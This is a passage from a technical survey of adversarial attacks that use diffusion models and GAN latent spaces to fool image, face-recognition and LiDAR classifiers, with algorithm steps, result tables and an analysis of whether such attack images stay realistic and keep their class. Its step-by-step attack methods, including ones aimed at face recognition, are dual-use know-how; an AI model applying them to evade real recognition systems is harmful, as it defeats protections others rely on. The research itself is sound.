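$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + s_a \sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar x_{t-1}).$$
4. If there is a reference photograph, add the noise of level $t-1$ to it and mix it in:
$$x_{t-1} = (1 - m) \odot \tilde x_{t-1} + m \odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$
The map $m$, with values from 0 to 1, marks the regions that most support the classifier's answer $y$.
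5. After the last of 1,000 steps, compute the classifier's gradient on the finished image, use it to adjust the starting noise, and repeat the whole process. The program does three rounds.

Step 3 is the derived step with an adjustable strength, $s_a = 0.3$, except that it computes the gradient at the sampled point instead of the mean. It also passes the noisy state directly to the classifier. For attacks on face recognition, Huang and Tang use $\hat x_0$ instead, because the recognition network was trained on clean images.

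Step 4 affects how to interpret the image-quality scores. The reference photograph contains no noise at the end, so wherever $m$ equals 1, the finished image consists of the photograph's own pixels. When ScoreAdv uses a reference, it therefore copies part of the object and redraws the rest.

Huang and Tang tested 1,000 ImageNet images on ten networks. The table gives success rates in percent when the attack uses the gradients of one network. AdvDiff is an earlier attack that also adds a classifier's gradient during denoising.

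| Gradients from | ScoreAdv, same network | ScoreAdv, nine others | AdvDiff, nine others | PGD, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 23.8 |
| VGG-19 | 100.0 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 20.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 18.9 |
| ViT-B | 88.7 | 57.3 | 50.3 | 25.0 |

ScoreAdv's images had an FID of 44.9, an LPIPS (perceptual distance from the reference) of 0.124 and an SSIM of 0.832. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and is 1 for identical images. PGD's scores were clearly worse, at 72.7, 0.276 and 0.654. AdvDiffuser, a diffusion attack that applies PGD to the intermediate states, came close to ScoreAdv with 45.4, 0.137 and 0.830. The quality comparison omits AdvDiff, whose success rates were closest to ScoreAdv's.

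A combination of several pixel-attack techniques also transferred slightly better than ScoreAdv from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 (51.3% against 46.7%) and to ViT-B (44.8% against 40.1%), though its SSIM was only 0.682. Here the diffusion model's advantage is more in how the images look than in how often they fool unseen networks. In face recognition, however, ScoreAdv images made against one network fooled two others 83.9% and 97.5% of the time on a standard set of faces, compared with 26.3% and 24.0% for the best competing attacks. The attack pulls each face towards that of another person, so some of the altered faces may really resemble that person.

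### DDIM inversion

To start from a photograph without copying its pixels, a search needs the noise from which the model would reproduce it. The standard sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, so no single $x_T$ leads to a given image. DDIM, a sampling method from 2020, leaves the randomness out. It estimates the clean image and then puts back the estimated noise at the next lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_{t-1}}\;\hat\eta(x_t, t, c).$$

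The image now depends only on $x_T$ and $c$, and the program can run the steps backwards:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;\frac{x_{t-1} - \sqrt{1 - a_{t-1}}\;\hat\eta(x_{t-1}, t, c)}{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}} + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\hat\eta(x_{t-1}, t, c).$$

An exact reversal would need the noise estimate at $x_t$, which isn't available yet, so the program uses the estimate at $x_{t-1}$. For example, if a single value is 1, with $a_{t-1} = 0.64$, $a_t = 0.36$ and a noise estimate of 0.5, the estimated clean value is $(1 - 0.6 \times 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875$, and the noisier value is $0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.925$. On the way back, the value returns to exactly 1 if the network estimates 0.5 again, but to 0.977 if it estimates 0.55. Smaller steps keep the two estimates closer together.

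GAN inversion has to search for a code or train an encoder, whereas DDIM inversion runs the existing network once per step. The inverted noise $x_T$ can also store more detail than a GAN code because it is as large as the image being denoised. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion nearly reproduces the original image from its inverted noise. But after a slight change to that noise, especially an adversarial one, the result may no longer look like the original.

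### Preference alignment: likeness against attack strength

Jiang and colleagues try to fix this before the attack begins. Preference alignment usually means adjusting an image generator to what its users like. Here the user is an attacker who wants the image to still look like the photograph but also to fool classifiers. These goals conflict, and a search that pursues both at once can raise the success rate by making the image look less like the photograph. Jiang and colleagues therefore handle the two goals one after the other.

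The first stage fine-tunes the model on the one photograph. It keeps the network's original weights fixed and trains a LoRA, a small set of added weights, to estimate the noise in noisy copies of that photograph. Afterwards, the model tends to reproduce the photograph even from disturbed noise.

The second stage inverts the photograph and attacks the starting noise. In each of ten rounds the program denoises, classifies the image and moves every number in $x_T$ by 0.04 in the direction that raises the loss, with momentum from earlier rounds. A projection keeps each number within 0.4 of its original value. (Ten steps of 0.04 add up to exactly 0.4, so with these settings the projection never has anything to do.) Two additions help the images to fool other networks:

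- During the last ten denoising steps, the program also adds the classifier's gradient to the noise estimate. It classifies a blend of the clean estimate and the original photograph, with more of the photograph when the noise is strong.
- It averages the gradient over many variants of the image, made by mixing the finished picture with the clean estimates from earlier steps and randomly resizing, padding and brightening the result.

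The gradient with respect to $x_T$ must pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. One version of the method, APA-SG, skips backpropagation through the steps and treats their combined derivative as a constant. The other, APA-GC, computes the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten networks, and any misclassification counted as a success. Using gradients from ResNet-50, APA-GC fooled ResNet-50 99.7% of the time and the other nine networks 88.0% of the time on average. On those nine, APA-SG averaged 75.3%, and ACA, an earlier attack on inverted noise, averaged 59.5%. These networks misclassified 6.8% of the unaltered photographs and 7.6% after the fine-tuned model had reconstructed them, so reconstruction errors explain very little of the success.

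The two additions account for much of APA-SG's advantage over ACA. Without them, its success rate was only 48.3%, lower than ACA's. Using the gradient in the denoising steps alone raised this to 54.9%, averaging alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the image close to the original photograph. APA-GC had an LPIPS of 0.23 and an SSIM of 0.69, better than ACA's 0.37 and 0.61, but its images still differed visibly from the photographs. The method also did worse than ACA against an adversarially trained vision transformer, fooling it 42.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ACA.

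### Searching text embeddings

*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches the text embedding instead. It gives Stable Diffusion a prompt that names the true class, then optimises the embedding of the class name so that a classifier mislabels the generated image. A penalty keeps the embedding close to the original. The method generates new images, so it doesn't need a photograph or inversion. However, it takes the true label from the original prompt, so if the altered embedding no longer means "cat", the classifier may be correct not to label the image a cat.

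Jiang and colleagues built a version of APA-GC that changes the embedding of the whole prompt and leaves the inverted noise alone. Its images stayed much closer to the photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.09 and an SSIM of 0.82. The fine-tuned model scored an SSIM of 0.85 without any attack, so most of the remaining loss came from reconstruction. But the success rate on the nine other networks fell from 88.0% to 62.1%. The embedding influences the image only through the diffusion model's noise estimates, which may be why it gives the attacker less control.

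### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the denoising altogether. They use only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into a latent of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. The program starts from the photograph's latent $z_0$ and takes 150 gradient steps to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[L(f(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z))), y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\; 0\}.$$

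The first term raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image, averaged over random resizing and cropping $\tau$, so that the attack still works on classifiers that prepare their input differently. The second penalises pixel changes beyond $\epsilon = 16/255$, as Song and colleagues penalise large moves in $z$. Every ten steps, the program slightly blurs the difference between $z$ and $z_0$ to remove small artefacts.

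The attack used gradients from ResNet-50 and fooled that network every time. The reported average success rate of 89.9% includes ResNet-50. Over the other eight networks, the average is 88.7%, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best competing attack. The gain came from vision transformers, where the attack averaged 86.5% and BFA averaged 72.8%. BFA did better on three of the four convolutional networks other than ResNet-50.

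The attack reduces image quality. The FID was 96.9, the LPIPS 0.235 and the SSIM 0.742, and in a small user study people took only 19% of the images for unaltered photographs. Encoding and decoding without any attack already gave an FID of 34.6 and an SSIM of 0.843. The penalty also fails to keep the pixel changes within $\epsilon$. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255, which is larger than $\epsilon$, so the comparison disadvantages attacks that stay strictly within 16/255.

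Shaar and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to the decoder, which turns latent changes into smooth, low-frequency changes in the image. In support, they measured more energy at low frequencies than in the competing attacks. However, blurring the latent change lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%, when it should have raised it if smoothness caused the transfer. This test is inconclusive because blurring also makes the change smaller.

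The three methods compare as follows when they use ResNet-50's gradients:

| Method | What it changes | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on other networks | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv | Denoising steps, starting noise | 97.6% | 51.2% | 0.832 | 0.124 |
| APA-GC | Inverted noise, late denoising steps | 99.7% | 88.0% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| APA-GC, prompt version | Text embedding | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0.82 | 0.09 |
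| Latent Transfer Attack | Autoencoder latent | 100.0% | 88.7% | 0.742 | 0.235 |

The rows come from different experiments with different sets of other networks, and ScoreAdv has the harder task of producing a chosen wrong class. Even so, the two attacks with the highest success on other networks have the worst likeness scores. Both Jiang and colleagues and Shaar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the settings of their own methods.

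### Latent geometric chords

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is avoidable if the program decodes two latents and adds only their difference to the photograph. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, write the adversarial image as

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Dec}(z) - \mathrm{Dec}(z_0), \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(x).$$

At $z = z_0$ this equals the photograph exactly, even if the decoder is poor. They use an autoencoder based on the VGG-16 classifier, without a diffusion model, but the same subtraction would work with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

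Like Latent-HSJA, the attack uses only the classifier's predictions and estimates the direction of the decision boundary from random samples. It then searches along a semicircle whose diameter is the line from $z_0$ to the current boundary point, so every other point on the semicircle is closer to $z_0$. Turning by an angle $\psi$ from the old direction multiplies the distance to $z_0$ by $\cos\psi$, so a turn of 60° halves it. The attack finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the angle between a point that fools the classifier and one that doesn't.

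When the attack had to make ResNet-50 predict a chosen wrong class, the method reached an SSIM of 0.960 and an LPIPS of 0.075 after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, which searches pixels, reached 0.726 and 0.290. When any wrong class counted as success, the LPIPS after 5,000 queries was between 0.010 and 0.019 across the standard networks, slightly above the abstract's figure of "below 0.01". Pixel searches sometimes found changes with a smaller $L_2$ distance. Against a vision transformer, the best pixel search had a distance of 1.7, compared with 3.1 for the latent method.

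The even more favourable comparison with Latent-HSJA on faces is hard to trust. The figures for Latent-HSJA are identical to those Na and colleagues published for their own classifier, but Khine and colleagues attack a different one. The two papers also use the same name for different similarity scores, one measuring face-recognition similarity and the other structural similarity.

In an attack on one photograph, $z_0$ is fixed, so the reachable images are a shifted copy of the decoder's range and have at most $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of latent coordinates. Khine and colleagues argue that the subtraction doubles the size of the search space, but the bound they prove, at most $2k$ dimensions, is for the set of all possible differences between two decoded images. Because the range is shifted, $x'$ need not be an image that the decoder can produce, so its realism depends on the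 change being small, as in a pixel attack.

### LiDAR range images

Guided diffusion attacks can also use LiDAR range images instead of photographs. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser pulses, and a range image stores these distances in a grid with one row for each vertical angle. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris et al., 2026) uses 64 × 1,024 range images to attack networks that label every pixel as road, car and so on. Its diffusion model generates each image from a map of these labels, which also provides the correct label for each pixel.

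The program takes 50 DDIM steps. It leaves the first half alone so that the overall scene can form, and then follows each step with a move of fixed length $s$ along the gradient $g$ of the labelling loss:

$$z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}^{\text{DDIM}} + s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

DDIM sampling adds no randomness, so running it from the same starting noise without the attack produces a clean version of each scan, and any difference between the two comes from the guidance. The attacks on photographs lack such a precise experimental control.

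The table shows results for 1,024 scans, using gradients from a network called CENet. The drop is the relative fall in the average overlap between predicted and correct regions. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and the clean twins had a FRID of 106.9.

| Attack | Drop, CENet | Drop, second network | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, $s = 3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s = 6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
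| Guided diffusion, $s = 10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon = 0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon = 0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues point out that guidance at $s = 6$ transfers much better than the weakest version of SegPGD, a pixel attack designed for this task. But the next-weakest version of SegPGD beats the guided attack at $s = 6$ and $s = 10$ on both networks and has a better FRID. On this evidence, the diffusion attack has no general advantage. The generated scans also make the test weak, because CENet's average overlap on their clean counterparts was only 9.2 out of 100.

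Choosing when guidance starts gives some control over the kind of change. Bouras and colleagues found that, at $s = 6$, starting after a quarter of the steps instead of half increased the drop on CENet from 46.8% to 53.6% but worsened the FRID from 108.6 to 123.2.

### Compression is not disentanglement

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and its Stable Diffusion latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. This reduces the computation a search needs, but the latent is still laid out like a small image. Each of its 4,096 positions corresponds mainly to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so changing one value alters a patch of the image, and turning a head changes the values at hundreds of positions. A StyleGAN style value, by contrast, scales a whole feature map, so a single number can change the hair wherever it appears. The autoencoder of Khine and colleagues also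 shows this difference. It was trained on ImageNet and works on faces without retraining, which a code for the factors of variation in one subject would struggle to do.

Starting noise doesn't provide separate controls either. GAN training can shape how the input space is arranged, and StyleGAN has a mapping network for that purpose. Diffusion training can't do this, because the best possible noise estimate depends only on the training images and the noise levels. With a deterministic sampler, that estimate also determines which noise produces which image, and the training objective doesn't favor an arrangement with one factor per coordinate.

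The order of a diffusion model's denoising steps is its closest counterpart to StyleGAN's layers. Jiang and colleagues describe the early, noisy steps as setting structure and the later ones as refining detail. Guiding only the late steps therefore limits an attacker's search in roughly the same way as changing only StyleGAN's fine styles. But changing an early step affects every step after it, whereas in StyleGAN the coarse styles can change while the fine ones stay fixed.

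### Separate controls for diffusion models

Researchers have added a compact code to diffusion models, found one inside them, and trained controls for single attributes.

*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) takes the first route, training an encoder together with the diffusion model. The encoder turns a photograph into a code of 512 numbers, which scale and shift the denoising network's feature maps much as StyleGAN's styles do. DDIM inversion stores whatever the code misses in $x_T$, mostly fine random detail such as the placement of hairs. This split resembles the one between StyleGAN's $w$ and its noise inputs. A linear classifier can find directions in the code for attributes such as smiling, as in InterFaceGAN, but single coordinates still don't correspond to single factors.

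*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses this model to alter photographs so that face-recognition systems misidentify the people in them. It encodes a face, keeps $x_T$ fixed and optimises the 512-number code against a recognition network. The search can therefore change the face's expression or shape while preserving most of the random detail. But because it changes all 512 numbers together, a successful image doesn't show which attribute caused the misidentification. Searches in StyleGAN's coarse styles have the same weakness.

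The second route uses features already inside the denoising network, so it needs no new encoder. This network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a coarse grid of features, called the bottleneck, and then expands it again. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) edited images by shifting the bottleneck features. The same shift, such as one that adds a smile, had a similar effect on different images, whereas shifts in $x_T$ do not. The bottleneck is still a grid, and its values change at every denoising step, so someone has to find a useful direction before a search can use it.

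Concept Sliders, from a 2023 paper of that name by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, are the closest counterpart to StyleGAN's single style values. Each slider is a LoRA that learns one change from a pair of opposite prompts. For age, training moves the noise estimate for "person" by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{p} \big[\hat\eta(x_t, t, (\text{old}, p)) - \hat\eta(x_t, t, (\text{young}, p))\big],$$

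where $p$ runs over attributes that should stay the same, such as ethnic groups. Each $p$ appears in both prompts, so its own effect largely cancels. After training, one number sets the strength of the slider, and several sliders can work together. Gandikota and colleagues also trained sliders on pairs of images that differed in a single StyleGAN style value, which carried StyleGAN's controls over to Stable Diffusion.

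An attack could search over ten slider strengths instead of 16,384 latent values, and the strengths it found would show directly how much of each change had fooled the classifier. The closest existing work, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), uses LoRA sliders to apply changes such as snow at gradually increasing strength, rather than searching over strengths, and records when classifiers begin to fail. Sliders can also change attributes they were not meant to change. If Stable Diffusion associates old age with glasses, a slider trained with the prompts "old" and "young" can also add glasses unless they are among the attributes $p$.

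## Whether the images found stay realistic and keep their class

Latent attacks with StyleGAN and with diffusion models share the same justification. As Poursaeed and colleagues argue, the trained generator confines the search to realistic images, so the mistakes the search finds are weaknesses on natural images.

1. Training made the generator produce realistic images from typical codes, the kind that a random draw is likely to give.
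2. The search starts from a typical code and stays near typical codes.
3. The images it finds are therefore realistic.

To count these images as the classifier's mistakes, we also have to assume that they keep the class they started with.

### The shell of typical codes

For a Gaussian code of 512 numbers, we can calculate which codes are typical. The squared length of $z$ is the sum of 512 squares, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so

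$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = 512, \qquad \mathrm{sd}\left(\|z\|^2\right) = \sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32.$$

The length itself is about $\sqrt{512} = 22.6$, with a standard deviation of about $32/(2 \times 22.6) = 0.71$. About 99.7% of codes lie in a thin shell, with lengths between 20.5 and 24.7. The density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that the probability of a code having a length below 11.3 is less than $10^{-70}$.

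Two random codes are almost perpendicular, so they lie about $22.6\sqrt{2} = 32$ apart. Their midpoint has a length of 16, more than nine standard deviations inside the shell, so a long straight move can leave the typical region. A short move usually stays in it. For example, changing every coordinate by 0.1 moves the code by 2.26, and if the move is perpendicular to $z$, as most directions nearly are, the length rises only to $\sqrt{512 + 5.12} = 22.7$. StyleGAN rescales every $z$ to a length of 22.6 before the mapping network, so a search in its Z space can't leave the shell.

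A code can have the right length and still be atypical. For example, a code with 22.6 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others lies on the shell, but no random draw will resemble it. Most attacks on StyleGAN change $w$, the styles or the noise instead of $z$. The distribution of $w$ and the styles comes from training and has no simple formula, so researchers have to estimate from samples which values are typical.

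### Bad codes lie close to most codes

GAN training draws latent codes at random, so it reduces the share of codes that give bad images but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. If 1% of codes are bad, random sampling finds one about once in a hundred draws. A search for images the classifier gets wrong may find them much more often, because a classifier is likely to fail on images unlike those it was trained on.

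The bad codes are also never far away. Let $q$ be the share of codes that give unrealistic images. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of codes within a distance $r$ of a bad one is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $q = 1\%$, at least 9% of codes lie within 1 of a bad code, 49% within 2.3 and 95% within 4, although two random codes are typically 32 apart. A tenfold reduction of $q$ to 0.1% helps surprisingly little, since half of all codes still lie within 3.1 of a bad one. These figures hold whatever shape the bad region has. They don't prove that a search will end up there, because the classifier's gradient may lead elsewhere. But the argument needs realistic images from every code within reach of the search, and training only provides them for most codes.

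The fact that an image lies in the generator's range is therefore weak evidence that it is realistic or has kept its class. The range includes images from codes that a random draw would never give, and it grows as the search gains freedom. Separate vectors for each layer can produce images that no single $w$ can, and free noise inputs can reproduce parts of an arbitrary picture. The region that the search may enter matters more, and it depends on the search's starting point, variables and step limit. Poursaeed and colleagues seem to recognise this, as they set a maximum of ten steps to avoid unrealistic images in retraining.

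### Images between separate classes

When real images form separate groups, some latent codes will produce unrealistic images. Suppose a generator is meant to draw only zeros and sixes, and no real digit lies between the two. Its Gaussian codes form one connected region and the generator is continuous, so any path from a code for 0 to a code for 6 passes through images that are neither.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how common such images must be. Let $D$ be the distance between two groups of images, and suppose the generator stretches distances between codes by a factor of at most $L$. The codes for the two groups are then at least $D/L$ apart, and the codes in between give images that belong to neither. If the generator draws equally from both groups, the share $\alpha$ of its images that lie on the real manifold satisfies

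$$\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\, \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2\right) \le 1.$$

For $D/L = 0.1$, this limits $\alpha$ to 96%, and for $D/L = 1$ to 64%. A generator can narrow the gap by raising $L$, but then the image changes very quickly as the code crosses it. More groups make the problem worse. For a large number $M$ of equally common groups, of which the generator covers a share $\beta$, the bound approaches

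$$\alpha \le e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}\, e^{-\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(\beta M)}}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{D}{2L}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, full coverage and 1,000 groups, the formula gives 14%. It assumes the groups divide the code space into equal parts, and Tanielian and colleagues expect the true share to be lower.

Bad images in this gap are a particular problem for an adversarial search. The search looks for the point where the classifier's answer changes, and a good classifier of zeros and sixes changes its answer between the two groups. If the search stops at the first wrong answer, it may stop at an image that is neither digit.

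One remedy is to discard the codes at which the image changes fastest. Tanielian and colleagues estimate the speed by taking about ten tiny random steps $\delta_i$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ and computing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|g(z + \delta_i) - g(z)\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The digits that changed fastest with the latent code included some that looked like both a 0 and a 6. On MNIST, discarding the fastest-changing 20% of images raised precision, the share of generated images that count as realistic, from 91.2% to 93.3%. It lowered recall, the share of real images that the generator covers, from 93.7% to 91.8%. The filter is crude, since these figures imply that about 83% of the discarded images also counted as realistic. Tanielian and colleagues applied it to randomly drawn codes, so we don't know how well it would work on codes chosen by an adversarial search.

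*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) offers another remedy, which is to train several generators, each of which can cover a different group. In the MNIST comparison of Tanielian and colleagues, this gave a precision of 93.4%, almost the same as the filter's. Conditioning the generator on a class also helps, but it doesn't close gaps within a class. On ImageNet's varied "bubble" class, the class-conditional generator BigGAN still produced bad images where its output changed fastest. A StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms or faces should have fewer gaps than one trained on many kinds of object.

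### Objects the generator leaves out

A generator may also be unable to produce some real images, which makes the search's results incomplete but no less realistic. To look for missing objects, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a segmentation network to assign every pixel in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the two sets using the formula for FID, with the pixel area of each object class in place of Inception features.

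For bedrooms, an early Wasserstein GAN scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6, where lower scores mean a closer match to real images. Two random samples of real bedrooms differ by 5.57, so StyleGAN came close to the real distribution but did not match it. It generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Missing objects in random samples could just be rare, so Bau and colleagues also tested whether Progressive GAN could draw them at all. They split the generator $g$ into its early layers and its later layers $g_{\text{late}}$, and searched for an input to the later layers that would reproduce a given photograph. Any image that $g$ can produce, $g_{\text{late}}$ can produce too:

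$$\mathrm{range}(g) \subset \mathrm{range}(g_{\text{late}}).$$

The whole generator can't draw a fence if its later layers can't. The search itself could fail, but this is unlikely because it recovered generated images with an accuracy above 99%. In the reconstructed photographs, the generator left out large human figures and fences and filled the space as though they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. It also turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

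If a generator leaves out people, searching its images can't reveal that a classifier fails on bedrooms with people in them. When a search finds few mistakes, the classifier may be good, or the generator may not produce the difficult images. The best remedy is probably to compare object counts in generated and real images before the search and report what is missing, because Bau and colleagues leave open how to make a generator learn the omitted objects.

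### Rare combinations of layer styles

During training, StyleGAN takes the styles for each image from one latent code $w$ or, with mixing regularisation, from two. A search that changes each layer separately can reach combinations that never occurred in training. Even mixing codes at random makes the images less realistic, as combining four codes roughly doubled StyleGAN's FID.

Keeping each number within its usual range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two style values each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Values of 1 and −1 are each quite ordinary. For the pair, the distance from the mean that takes the correlation $\rho$ into account is

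$$\sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.9}{0.0975}} = 6.3$$

standard deviations. This combination almost never occurs, although a check on each value alone would accept it.

Some methods nevertheless use such checks, which may catch the largest errors. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) suspect that one latent search gave poor images because it did not keep the generator's activations within the range seen in training. A stricter remedy is to penalise differences between the layers' vectors, as the encoder e4e does. Taking small steps also helps. In a human study by Poursaeed and colleagues, their style changes made StyleGAN's images only slightly less convincing.

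### Noise inputs

StyleGAN's noise inputs undermine the claim that a latent search has few variables. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the generator has two noise images at each resolution from 4 × 4 upwards, which makes

$$2 \times (4^2 + 8^2 + 16^2 + \dots + 1024^2) = 2 \times 1{,}398{,}096 = 2{,}796{,}192$$

numbers. The finished picture has 3,145,728, so a search over the noise has 89% as many variables as a search over pixels. Three quarters of the noise inputs belong to the two layers at full resolution.

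It is much harder to stay in the shell of typical values here. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared length is 2,796,192, with a standard deviation of 2,365. A signed step of 0.2, the size Poursaeed and colleagues use for scenes, adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the average squared value if the signs are unrelated to the noise. This raises the squared length by about 111,800, or 47 standard deviations, so a single step takes the noise far outside the region the generator was trained on.

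People barely notice the change to the noise, because it makes the noise only 2% stronger. In the study by Poursaeed and colleagues, workers judged these images to be real almost as often as unaltered StyleGAN images. But the images look realistic because the change is faint, as with small pixel changes, and the manifold argument explains little of this. The simplest remedy is to keep the noise fixed and search only the styles. Redrawing the noise several times after the search would also help, since a classifier's mistake that disappears with new noise depended on one particular noise pattern.

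### Errors on the manifold itself

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a case in which the manifold is known exactly, which bears on whether a search would still find adversarial examples with a perfect generator. The data are random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on.

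A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, made no errors on 20 million more. PGD still found errors when started from random points, with each result rescaled to its original length to keep it on its sphere. The rescaling ensured that the true class could not change and that every result was as genuine as the original data. On the inner sphere, the errors were an average of 0.18 from their starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

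High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for $n = 500$. Suppose the classifier gets every point wrong whose first coordinate exceeds 0.104. This region holds only 1% of the sphere, since its edge is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, but an average point is only about 0.1 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the errors does much better. If the classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

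$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Even at one error in ten million points, this is only 0.23. Networks of three different designs came close to the bound whenever they made enough errors to measure.

The errors are avoidable, because a classifier could measure each point's length. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack. The method works because random points on a sphere of radius $r$ lie about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so points on the inner sphere are closer together than points on the outer one. A network whose design suited the problem also reached a perfect solution in experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, but only with unlimited training data.

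The geometry of MNIST digits doesn't force errors to be as close to the digits as they are in trained networks. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical region of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

The spheres experiment shows that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, which supports searching for them in latent space. But it also weakens one reason to care about the results of that search, because an error can be perfectly realistic and still be so rare that it would never occur in ordinary use.

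### When the true class changes

A realistic image can still have the wrong label. When Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted faces into male and female, the search removed some men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine. They counted the classifier's new answer as wrong, but if people would also change their answer after seeing the altered face, the classifier was right. Their labelling study did not test this, because the workers saw only scenes, cars and cats.

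The geometry of the code space makes this a serious problem for any generator that covers both classes. If half of all codes give men's faces and half give women's, then by the isoperimetric inequality at least 68% of the codes for men lie within a distance of 1 from a code for a woman, and at least 95% lie within 2. Both distances are smaller than 2.26, which is how far a code moves when every coordinate changes by 0.1. A search can therefore cross the real boundary between the classes without going far or producing an unrealistic image. A generator trained only on bedrooms is safer, because its typical codes all give bedrooms.

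Riccio and Tonella measured realism and class separately for five programs that generate test images for classifiers. Two search latent spaces. Sinvad adds a random number to one coordinate of a latent code at a time. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's early layers and keeps the activations within the range seen in training. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, and DeepJanus changes a line drawing of a digit.

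The researchers generated 100 images per program for MNIST and for the house numbers in SVHN, and 20 for ImageNet. Every image started as a 5 or a pizza, and the classifier got every finished image wrong. Two people judged each image, 220 people in all. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image showed no digit. An image was valid if it showed something from the task's classes, whether or not it was still a 5. The table gives the share of valid images, followed by the share of valid images that kept their class, and leaves out images on which the two people disagreed about validity or class:

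| Program | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad (latent code) | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (early layers) | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepJanus (drawing) | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

On SVHN, nearly all of Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. In most of the rest, the search had produced a different digit, so these images don't show the classifier misreading a 5. On MNIST, where digits are easy to read, the two latent methods kept the class in little more than half of the valid images, while DLFuzz kept it in 99%.

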